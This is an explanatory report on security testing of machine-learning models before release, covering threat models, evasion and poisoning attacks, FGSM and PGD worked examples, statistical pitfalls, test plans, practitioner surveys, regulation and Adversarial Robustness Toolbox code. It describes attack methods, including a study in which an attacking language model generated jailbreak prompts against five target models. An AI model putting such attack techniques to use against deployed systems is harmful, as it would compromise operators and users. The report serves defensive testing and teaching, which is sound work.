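# Testing the security of machine-learning models before deployment: budgets, sample sizes and toolkits

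## What does a security test of a machine-learning model measure?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. During training, a procedure uses many examples to adjust the model's internal numbers (the weights), and the finished model then produces outputs for new inputs. Ordinary testing measures how often those outputs are right on typical inputs. A security test measures how well the model withstands deliberate attack. The tester plays the attacker, under written rules, and counts how often the attack works.

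Ordinary testing cannot replace a security test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to such tests, gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of triggering the failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for it.

### Four kinds of attack

The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library for running such tests, sorts the threats into evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference.

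- An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs and so defeated a sign classifier.
- A poisoning attack corrupts the model while it is learning. Around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails in an attempt to mislead its spam filter, which kept learning from new mail.
- An extraction attack copies the model. A customer of an online prediction service sends it many queries and uses the answers to build a model that does the same job.
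- An inference attack draws out facts about the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, then showing that a person's record was in the training set reveals the diagnosis.

These examples expand slightly on those in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which groups extraction and inference as privacy attacks. Evasion is the easiest of the four for learning how the measurements work.

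### The threat model

Before attacking a model, the tester writes down what kind of attacker it should withstand. This description, called the threat model, covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits.

Attackers have different goals. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a spam filter, where one attacker wants to get a single message through and another wants to cause so many false alarms that nobody can use the filter. With an image classifier, the attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

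An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where the attacker has the model's internals, to black-box, where the attacker sees only its outputs. Testers often assume white-box access even when no real attacker would have it. Carlini and colleagues justify this with an old rule of cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

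Access means what the attacker can use or change, which may be the training data, the inputs, or only a query form that returns a label. Limits restrict things such as how much of an image the attacker may change or how many queries the service will answer.

Suppose a small team has one week, one rented GPU and 10,000 labelled test images to check a ten-class image classifier. The team might define a threat model in which the attacker wants any wrong label, knows the weights, can edit the image file but not the training data, and can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such terms make a claim of robustness testable and limit what counts as breaking it, so an attack that changes colour values by 40 would not disprove a claim about changes of up to 8.

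Real attackers do not have to stay within the limits set for a test. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any optimisation. Carlini and colleagues accept that a limit on the size of the change is a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model which fails under small, precisely bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. A bad score is therefore a much more reliable guide than a good one to how a model will perform against real attackers.

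### The bound and the three rates

The perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the test allows. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the commonest version for images is

max over all features j of |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε

so that no single colour value moves by more than ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, the team's limit is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Other versions limit the straight-line distance between x and x′, or the number of features that change. For malware the size of the change hardly matters, because what the attacker needs is a program that still does its damage.

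Now let N be the number of test inputs, C the number that the model gets right before any attack, and S the number that it gets right both before and after the attack. Then

benign accuracy = C / N

robust accuracy = S / N

attack success rate = (C − S) / C

If the team's model classifies 9,400 of the 10,000 images correctly, and still classifies 5,200 of those correctly after the attack, its benign accuracy is 94%, its robust accuracy is 52% and the attack success rate is 44.7%.

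The attack success rate depends on which inputs it is computed over. The definitions here follow *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026), which uses only the inputs that the model got right before the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by the whole dataset. If a tester does that and counts the 600 images that the model got wrong before the attack as successes, the same test yields a rate of 48%. Cinà and colleagues also warn that the rate depends heavily on ε, which is why researchers often plot robust accuracy over a range of bounds. A robust accuracy means very little unless the report also gives the ε and the attack used.

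Even a fully labelled figure is an average, and it can hide inputs that are far more fragile than the rest. Jung and Szyller took 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced each correct label with the one that a reference model ranked as the most likely mistake. They then trained a classifier on the altered set with a method meant to make it robust. An ordinary attack at ε = 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of the eligible test images. On the planted images whose false label the model had learned, an attack within the same bound restored the original label 91.10% of the time. This shows how far some inputs can differ from the average, but it doesn't estimate everyday risk, because the team chose images close to the boundary between two classes and mislabelled them on purpose.

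### How a gradient attack finds its change

Most white-box evasion attacks use the gradient, which lists how fast the model's error rises as each input feature increases. The attacker then changes every feature in the direction that raises the error.

Two features are enough to see this. Let u and v be the changes that an attacker makes to them, and let the classifier compute a score

s = 0.65 + 3u + 0.5v

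The model picks the right class when the score is positive and the wrong one when it is negative. The original input scores 0.65. The attacker wants to push the score below zero by changing each feature by at most ε = 0.2. Since the score rises with both features, the one-step attack lowers each by the full 0.2. The new score is 0.65 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the model picks the wrong class.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method. In symbols the change is

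δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the model's error and ∇ₓJ its gradient with respect to the input. For a straight-line score like the one above, no allowed change does more damage. The score can drop by at most ε × (3 + 0.5), so at ε = 0.1 it stays at 0.30 or higher, and the failure of the attack amounts to a proof. On a straight-line classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

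Small changes have a large effect because they add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each value has a weight of either +0.01 or -0.01, and the attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the score shifts by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.017.

Neural networks, though, are not straight lines. Add one term to the toy classifier, so that its two features interact:

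s = 0.65 + 3u + 0.5v + 10uv

The gradient at the starting point is the same as before, so the one-step attack makes the same move, to u = −0.2 and v = −0.2. This time the score is 0.35 and the model's answer is still correct, because the slope the attack followed held only near the starting point.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and reads the gradient afresh before each one. If a step carries a feature past the perturbation bound, the attack pulls it back to the edge, which is the "projection" in the name. With α for the step size and Π for the pulling back, the rule is

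δ(next) = Π( δ + α · sign(∇ₓJ at x + δ) )

Steps of α = 0.1 on the curved classifier go as follows.

| Step | Slope of the score in u and v | Move, before pulling back | Position (u, v) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | 0.65 |
| 1 | 3 and 0.5 | both down | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 and −0.5 | u down, v up | (−0.2, 0) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 and −1.5 | to (−0.3, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.10 |
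| 4 | 4 and −1.5 | to (−0.3, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.25 |

At the second step the slope in v has changed sign, so PGD reverses direction in v, and by the third step the model gives the wrong answer. Jung and Szyller ran 20 steps per image, starting from the unmodified image. Many testers start from a random point inside the bound and add restarts, which are new runs from other starting points. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using the one-step method as the only attack. Its inventors meant it to show how nearly linear these networks are, and a model can learn to resist it while remaining vulnerable to other attacks.

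### What a failed attack leaves open

PGD fooled the same curved classifier on that input, but a tester who had stopped after the one-step attack would have recorded it as robust there.

Results of this kind are therefore one-sided. When an attack succeeds, the tester holds an altered input that anyone can feed to the model, and the weakness is beyond dispute. When it fails, as *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) points out, the tester does not know whether some other attack would have worked on the same input. Every input that is truly robust survives every attack, but some inputs survive only because the attack was poor. For a given set of inputs and a given ε, it follows that

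true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

and the measured figure is an upper bound. Running several attacks and counting an input as robust only if it survives all of them brings the bound down. If one attack fools the model on 40 of 100 images, another on 45, and 25 images appear in both groups, the model fails on at least 60.

The toy classifier is easy to check exactly, because its lowest score must lie at one of the four corners of the permitted square. But an image with 3,072 values has 2 to the power of 3,072 corners, and in a real network the worst point may not be a corner. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the exact check as computationally intractable in general, so testers rely on attacks, which give upper bounds. A lower bound requires a certificate, a guarantee that no change within ε alters the output on an input.

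The gap between the bound and the true robust accuracy can be large. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with the established ones of the time on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. For each established attack, there was at least one case where its estimate of robust accuracy was at least 50.4 percentage points higher than the new attack's. Those attacks are old now, but an established attack can still overestimate robust accuracy by this much.

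### Too few inputs, or too weak an attack

A measured robust accuracy can be wrong for two unrelated reasons, sampling error and search error. Sampling error arises because the test images are only a sample of the inputs the model will receive, and another sample would have given a slightly different number. It can make the measured accuracy too high or too low, and it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of inputs. Search error arises when an attack misses adversarial examples that exist. It always makes the measured accuracy too high, and testing more inputs does not reduce it.

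If the classifier's true robust accuracy is 44% over all the images it could be given, and the team's attack fails to find an existing adversarial example for a further 8% of images, the test will report 52% on average. The table gives the 95% confidence interval (the usual measure of sampling error) around the expected result for tests of different sizes. The last row shows a test with a stronger attack.

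| Images attacked | Share of images on which the attack misses a real weakness | Expected result | 95% interval | Includes the true 44%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 52% | 42.2% to 61.8% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 8% | 52% | 48.9% to 55.1% | No |
| 10,000 | 8% | 52% | 51.0% to 53.0% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 8% | 52% | 51.9% to 52.1% | No |
| 1,000 | 1% | 45% | 41.9% to 48.1% | Yes |

With 100 images, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true value. Testing more images with the same attack narrows the interval around the wrong number, so at a million images the result looks exact but is still 8 points too high. The better attack gives an interval that includes the true value with only 1,000 images.

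In practice nobody knows the figure in the second column. Statistical formulas can estimate the likely size of the sampling error from the results alone, but no such formula exists for the search error, and an attack that works well on one model may work badly on another. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) argues that an attack's strength depends on the defence it is used against. This matters to a team with one GPU and one week, which has to divide its time between attacking more images and attacking each image harder.

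## How do organisations decide what to test before release?

Before a team divides a week of GPU time between images and attacks, it writes a test plan. The plan starts from the threat model and adds the assets to protect, the attacks to run, the score needed to pass, the deadline, and the person who decides what happens if the model fails.

### Choosing the attacks

Suppose the ten-class image classifier belongs to an online marketplace. Sellers upload photographs, and the model sorts each one into a category. Every category has its own fees and rules, so some sellers gain from a wrong label. The site shows sellers only the chosen category. The company's own staff took and labelled the training photographs. The main asset to protect is correct sorting. The model also has some value, but the training photographs show ordinary products and contain nothing confidential.

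A team can rule out any kind of attack that requires something the system does not provide. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) lists the knowledge and capabilities required for the attacks that researchers study most. Applying this list to the marketplace gives a first version of the test plan.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Situation at the marketplace | Decision |
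|---|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The weights, and control of an input | Sellers control the photographs but do not have the weights | Run as the main test |
| Black-box evasion | Control of an input, and often the model's outputs | Every seller has both | Run a shorter test |
| Poisoning | The ability to change training images or labels | Only staff can do this, and the model does not learn from uploads | Leave out, but check who can edit the training files |
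| Extraction | Many queries and their outputs | Each account can upload 100 photographs a day | Leave out, but keep the limit |
| Membership inference | A candidate record and the model's outputs | Nobody gains by learning that a product photograph was in the training set | Leave out and record why |

No seller has the weights, but the team gives them to its main attack because that makes the test stricter.

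Organisations can choose the wrong tests if they misjudge what access an attacker needs. An attacker can create adversarial examples by sending a model queries and watching its answers. But a practitioner interviewed by Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* thought that only someone deep inside the company's systems could create them, even though the company offered its models to customers through a public interface. A test plan based on that belief would have left out the most likely attack.

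Researchers tend to make the opposite mistake. Grosse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all six attacks they examined could apply to real systems, but that published work often assumes attackers have too much access. Poisoning studies let the attacker alter an unrealistically large share of the training data, and studies of black-box evasion and extraction allow more queries than real services do. For the marketplace, a black-box test that stops at 100 queries would therefore be more informative about ordinary sellers than one that runs to 100,000.

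An earlier survey shows how practitioners justify dismissing an attack. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) described several attacks to 139 practitioners and asked why each was or was not relevant to their work. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach the data (14 replies), that the attack did not fit their use of the model (9) or that nobody would bother to try it (8). The replies about evasion followed the same pattern.

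These reasons are sound if someone has checked them. But five of the replies dismissing evasion were about the training data, which an evasion attack doesn't alter. The researchers had also included an invented attack in the questionnaire, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the finished model. Participants rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. If a team ranks threats by asking colleagues how worried they are, the ranking will reflect some of this confusion, so it's safer to ask what access each attack needs and then verify the answer.

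### Setting the pass criterion

The score that a model must reach should come from the harm that a failure would do. Say the marketplace expects 400 manipulated photographs a month, loses €20 whenever one gets through, and can accept losses of €2,000 a month. Human reviewers catch half of the wrong labels. If f is the share of manipulated photographs that the model gets wrong, the expected monthly loss is

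400 × f × 0.5 × €20 = €4,000 × f

so f can be at most 0.5, and the model needs a robust accuracy of at least 50%.

The calculation is rough, because sellers can choose what to upload and try again. If a seller submits three different photographs of the same item, each with an independent 50% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. Limiting repeat uploads might therefore improve security as much as using a better model.

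Next, the team needs a rule for acting on the score. It could pass the model if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 50%, fail it if the whole interval lies below 50%, and otherwise test more images. With 1,000 images, the model passes if its measured robust accuracy is 53.1% or more and fails if it is 46.9% or less. With all 10,000 images, the undecided range narrows to roughly 49% to 51%.

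This rule can still pass a model that misses the requirement if the attack is weak. In the earlier example, the classifier's true robust accuracy was 44%, six points below the requirement, but testing with a weak attack gave 52%. With that score, the team would be undecided after testing 1,000 images but would pass the model after testing all 10,000. Approving a model whose true failure rate is above the accepted limit is called false certification, and here the extra images made it more likely. So the plan also needs a condition on the attack before a model can pass, for instance that doubling the attack effort must lower the score by less than one point. A fail doesn't need this condition, because a stronger attack could only lower the score further.

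The finished plan fits in a short table.

| Part of the plan | Entry for the marketplace classifier |
|---|---|
| Asset | Correct sorting of uploaded photographs |
| Attacker | A seller who gains from any wrong label |
| Access | Control of the image file, with changes of at most 8/255 per colour value; the weights for the main test |
| Attacks | PGD with restarts on 1,000 randomly chosen images, then on more if the result is unclear; a black-box attack limited to 100 queries per image |
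| Pass | Interval entirely above 50%, and less than one point lost when attack effort doubles |
| Fail | Interval entirely below 50% |
| Deadline | First result on day 3, final result on day 6, one day in reserve |
| On failure | The product manager chooses between retraining, more human review and delay, and signs the decision |

The team should write the whole test plan before it sees any scores, since a 50% requirement is easy to lower to 45% just before launch. The plan should also record the exact version of any toolkit, because Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, classed only 5 of 28 such projects as active in January 2026.

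An organisation can respond to a failed test without making the model more robust. If the marketplace's reviewers caught three quarters of the wrong labels instead of half, the expected loss would be €2,000 × f, and even a model that failed on every manipulated photograph would stay within the limit. The 2023 paper *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* criticises an earlier review of attacks and defences for focusing on machine-learning remedies and overlooking changes to the larger system and the manager's decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

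It is hard for an organisation to decide what to test once the results have arrived. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports an interview with a tester in China whose team got a model to invent news of weather disasters. Managers first thought the material might work as social media promotion for the product, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. According to the tester, the managers wanted the defending team to win.

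### What practitioners say they test

The early studies found very little testing of this kind. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to whoever built the models and whoever handled security, sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said that they did not secure their machine-learning systems. When asked which attack would hurt them most, 10 organisations chose poisoning, 6 model theft and only 2 adversarial examples. The sample leaned heavily towards finance, health, government and other fields that take security seriously, and it left out startups, so the average company at the time was probably doing even less.

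Mink and colleagues looked for the reasons by interviewing 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited the participants through a freelancing site, with an advertisement that didn't mention security. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had proactively evaluated a model for such attacks. Others tried to break their models, but with odd formats and very large numbers, which are little help in judging whether a model can withstand a gradient attack. Responsibility was often unclear. Some interviewees assumed that the security department would deal with attacks on the model, although it had never worked with them.

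Practitioners also had little direct evidence that attacks were common. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3% of participants said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. After reading the descriptions, the researchers counted only five cases (3.6% of all participants) as attacks on machine learning, three of evasion and two of poisoning. In two of the evasion cases, both involving self-driving vehicles, the participants doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. In one poisoning case, workers who feared that automation would replace them had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Organisations that had experienced circumventions or expected to become targets had more protective measures, but company size made no significant difference to the number of measures.

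These studies are old, and newer ones do not replace them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Participants with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. The sample is too small for this to be more than a hint, but it fits what Mink and colleagues heard.

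Much of the newer research concerns generative AI, where adversarial testing is usually called red-teaming. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in or close to this work in China. Testing often took place after development, just before release, when the results could hardly influence the design. Of the 15 interviewees who were red-teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. One group at a social media company divided a list of keywords among its members and discussed nothing outside it.

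A list like that limits what the test can find, and even the wording of an instruction can change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found large differences in how they described the task. The team then rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model. The model produced 100 prompts per version, and the team tried every prompt on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

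Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad kind of harm or one exact harm than when they named something in between. Success rates were also higher when the instructions included examples, and lower when they defined the harm. The attacker was a language model, so human testers might respond differently. Still, two teams that test the same model for the same harm could report different attack success rates because they worded the instructions differently, which is a good reason to publish the instructions with the score. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of red-teaming exercises.

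### How much time, staff and hardware teams have

Evidence on how organisations decide what to test is fragmentary. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues found that 6 of 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to machine-learning security, all of them large companies or government bodies. Several of Mink and colleagues' interviewees said that projects were too short for any work on defences. One, a defence contractor, thought that proper protection would take three or four expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. That estimate is for defending systems, not for testing one model.

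Thirteen interviewees in Ren and colleagues' generative-AI study stated the size of their red team. Their answers ranged from 4 to 50 people, and ten of the answers were between 6 and 15. Not all team members were full-time testers. Some were engineers with other duties, and some were university researchers. More than half of the study's participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

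Feffer and colleagues found that some exercises had time limits, ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks, while others capped the number of queries. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (a 2026 paper by the developers of an automated testing system) reports a case study that took about three hours with a limited set of attacks. The developers say that even their comprehensive assessments take days rather than weeks, but this reflects their experience with their own product, which they already know how to use.

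None of these studies measured how many GPU hours or how much money a team has for a security test. The 2022 questionnaire had 32 questions, none about hours, testing staff or hardware. The week and single GPU in the running example are therefore assumptions. A week is within the range of times that Feffer and colleagues found for generative AI, but it is unknown whether a week and one GPU are typical for a company releasing an image classifier.

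### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not specify an attack algorithm, perturbation bound, sample size or computing budget. It leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to later work, which the European Commission must encourage.

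*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A classifier that sorts product photographs would probably not count as high-risk.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a stated property over a given range of inputs. Both parts let the tester choose the property and the range, and neither requires a minimum number of test inputs, a particular attack or a set computing budget.

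The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223 in 2025 and later turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Developers must put every model they release through a security assessment, and organisations that operate AI systems must test those systems before deployment. The baseline recommends independent testers with relevant skills, but it does not specify a sample size, which attacks to test or how much computing to use.

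The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives testers a shared vocabulary and describes known attacks and their remedies. A team can use it to check its list of threats for obvious gaps. It imposes no requirements and does not specify how many images to attack or for how long.

Safety engineering has numerical limits, such as the failure rates in IEC 61508, but none of these four texts contains an equivalent for deliberate attacks. One company could attack 200 images with a one-step method, another could attack 10,000 using PGD with many restarts, and both could report that they had tested for adversarial examples. An auditor would have to read the test plans to tell the two tests apart.

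### Outside assessors of frontier models

The developers of the most capable AI models have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies, with far more access than customers have. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

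*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Like the keyword list at the social media company, the agreed scope limits what assessors can examine and therefore what they can report. Because they work inside the company, they can start earlier than many of the testers in Ren and colleagues' study, who first saw a product in the last days before its release.

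Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors and companies will have to agree the scope of the initial work before those standards exist.

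## What does the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox do?

The marketplace's test plan includes PGD with restarts and a black-box attack that stops at 100 queries. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free Python library, has ready-made versions of both. Programming them from the published papers would take up part of the team's week, and a small mistake could weaken an attack without anyone noticing. ART also contains defences, certification methods and measures of robustness.

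### History

IBM released ART in April 2018. By version 0.3.0 later that year, the library worked with four neural-network frameworks, and its developers still aimed it mainly at image recognition. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* also describes how they sped up an attack that alters features in pairs. A small colour image with 3,072 values has about 4.7 million pairs. The developers found that they could simply take the two values with the largest gradients, which made the attack practical on large images.

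Version 1.0, released in 2019, extended ART to conventional models such as logistic regression and decision trees, and to data in tables (release notes on Safety CLI). IBM wanted to reach businesses, which often keep their data in tables. In July 2020 the company moved the project to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's group for open-source AI. Version 1.4, released the same year, was the first to cover evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference together, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for part of ART's development under a programme on protecting AI from deception, VentureBeat reported.

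Releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 67 releases of the toolbox, an average of one every five or six weeks up to July 2025. Version 1.20.1 came out on 7 July 2025 and was still the latest in June 2026, although OpenTrain recorded a change to the code in December 2025.

Many users run older versions of ART. Version 1.20.1 made up 62.8% of one quarter's downloads, according to the *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page on the download tracker pepy.tech. Two teams that both report using ART may have run different code.

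### One wrapper for every model

Neural networks, decision forests and remote prediction services each need different code to run. ART wraps each model in an estimator, which offers the same functions whatever the model. One function returns predictions, and another returns gradients if the model allows it. An attack calls only the estimator, so a single version of PGD can work on any wrapped model that supplies gradients.

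The wrapper also holds facts about the inputs. ART's *art.estimators* page lists the main ones:

- the clip range, which gives the lowest and highest value an input feature can have;
- the preprocessing, usually a number to subtract from each feature and a number to divide it by;
- any defences that act on the input before the model sees it, or on the output afterwards.

Each attack has a list of requirements for the wrapper, and ART checks the wrapper against this list before running the attack. It won't run PGD on a wrapper that offers only predictions. For black-box attacks, the tester can use a simpler wrapper, which needs a prediction function, the shape of the inputs and the number of classes. The prediction function can send each input to a live service and return the answer, so the tester doesn't need the model's weights.

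The output of an ART attack depends on its type, according to the toolkit's *art.attacks* page. An evasion attack returns altered inputs. Most poisoning attacks return altered training examples, and a few return a poisoned model. An extraction attack returns a copy of the model, and a membership inference attack returns a guess about whether each record was in the training data. The tester has to calculate robust accuracy or any other score separately.

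ART sorts its defences into five groups. Preprocessors alter inputs, for example by compressing an image, and postprocessors alter outputs. Trainers change how the model learns, transformers modify a model after training, and detectors flag suspicious inputs or training data. A team can put a defence in the wrapper and attack the defended model with the same code as before.

ART has three methods for producing certificates. Two trace the range of possible values through a network. The third, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. If the vote is too close, it abstains and by default returns a zero for every class. A script that picks the class with the highest score may record the abstention as a prediction of the first class, so the tester should count abstentions separately.

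### How many attacks, and on what data?

Published counts of ART's attacks differ. The project's site gives 39 attack modules, while *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* (Cankurt, 2026) gives more than 55. ART's documentation has 56 headings under evasion alone, but some attacks appear several times because they have separate versions for different frameworks. PGD, for instance, has four headings. The figures below count each attack once.

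| Attack type | Attacks in the documentation | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 47 | Mostly images; some attacks work on video, speech, tables or malware |
| Poisoning | 11 | Mostly images; one attack works on any numerical features, and another on any data that the tester can write a function to alter |
| Extraction | 3 | Images and other numerical inputs |
| Inference | 3 for membership, plus others that infer missing attributes or reconstruct training data | Tables and images |

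That makes 64 attacks, not counting the other kinds of inference attack. The total is approximate because the documentation index is out of date. It omits two evasion attacks that the developers added in version 1.19.0 (NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0*), and it still lists MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow. The developers removed support for both frameworks in version 1.20.0, along with any attacks that existed only for them (NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*).

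ART includes many attacks, but not all of them suit every model. One of the three extraction attacks works only on networks with two layers of a particular kind, which rules out most image classifiers. ART's developers say that it supports all data types, but their list of images, tables, audio and video omits text.

### A complete evasion test

Suppose the marketplace's photographs are 32-by-32-pixel colour images with values from 0 to 1. The model normalises each image before classifying it, by subtracting an average from each value and dividing by a measure of spread. The following program runs the first part of the test plan and assumes that `model`, `images`, `labels`, `mean` and `std` are already loaded.

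```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from art.attacks.evasion import FastGradientMethod, ProjectedGradientDescent
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier

np.random.seed(7)
torch.manual_seed(7)
chosen = np.random.choice(10000, 1000, replace=False)
x, y = images[chosen], labels[chosen]

wrapped = PyTorchClassifier(
    model, torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(), (3, 32, 32), 10,
    preprocessing=(mean, std), clip_values=(0.0, 1.0))

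def correct(inputs):
    return wrapped.predict(inputs).argmax(axis=1) == y

bound = 8 / 255
cheap = FastGradientMethod(wrapped, norm=np.inf, eps=bound)
strong = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    wrapped, norm=np.inf, eps=bound, eps_step=2 / 255,
    max_iter=20, num_random_init=5)

before = correct(x)
after_cheap = correct(cheap.generate(x, y))
after_strong = correct(strong.generate(x, y))
robust = before & after_cheap & after_strong
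print(before.mean(), robust.mean())
```

The program draws 1,000 of the 10,000 test images at random, because the first 1,000 might contain only one or two of the ten classes if the file is sorted by category.

ART's model wrapper takes images on their original scale and normalises them itself, so the team can state the perturbation bound in ordinary colour values. HEART, a library built on ART, has an example for a ten-class network in which the images and the clip range both use a scale of 0 to 255 and the wrapper divides by 255. A tester who wanted the marketplace's bound of 8/255 would have to enter 8 there.

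**Checking benign accuracy.** Before any attack, the team runs the unaltered images through the wrapper and compares the model's accuracy with the known figure of 94%. A much lower result means the wrapper is giving the model inputs in a different format from its training data, such as values on the wrong scale or colour channels in the wrong order. This check takes seconds, but it misses many mistakes, as the table shows.

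| Mistake | Effect | Benign accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images on a scale of 0 to 255 go to a model that expects 0 to 1 | The model sees inputs unlike any in its training data | Usually collapses | Meaningless |
| The scale is 0 to 255, but the bound is still 8/255 | The attack can change a colour value by only 0.03 of one level, which disappears when the file is saved | Normal | Far too high |
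| The team normalises the images before they reach the wrapper | If the spread is 0.25, a bound of 8/255 allows changes of only 2/255 in the original colours | Normal | Too high |
| The wrapper has no clip range | The attack can use colour values below 0 or above 1, which the image file cannot hold | Normal | Too low |
| The clip range is 0 to 1, but normalised values run from about −2 to 2 | Clipping pushes every negative value upwards, whatever the gradient | Normal | Unreliable |
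| The wrapper omits compression that the live site applies | The team attacks a different system from the one that sellers use | May look normal | Too high or too low |

Some wrong settings are obvious because they stop the program. For example, a GitHub user traced one attack's failure to a clip range in a form the code could not handle. The mistakes in the table are more dangerous because they still produce a plausible number.

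In ART, the tester chooses a norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change, and a bound on that size. The plan limits the change to each colour value, so it uses what ART calls the infinity norm. The same bound allows a different amount of change under another norm. If an attack moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images is about 1.74. A tester who selected the straight-line norm (`norm=2`) but left the bound at 8/255 would allow only one fifty-fifth of that distance, and the model would look far more robust than it is.

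Running PGD with a perturbation bound of zero is a quick check on the set-up. Robust accuracy should then equal benign accuracy, because the attack cannot change the inputs. If the two differ, the program has a bug.

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient per image, so it finishes quickly and the team can find faults early. Suppose the model still classifies 610 of the 1,000 images correctly after this attack. The team should look at a few altered images and confirm that no colour value has changed by more than 8/255.

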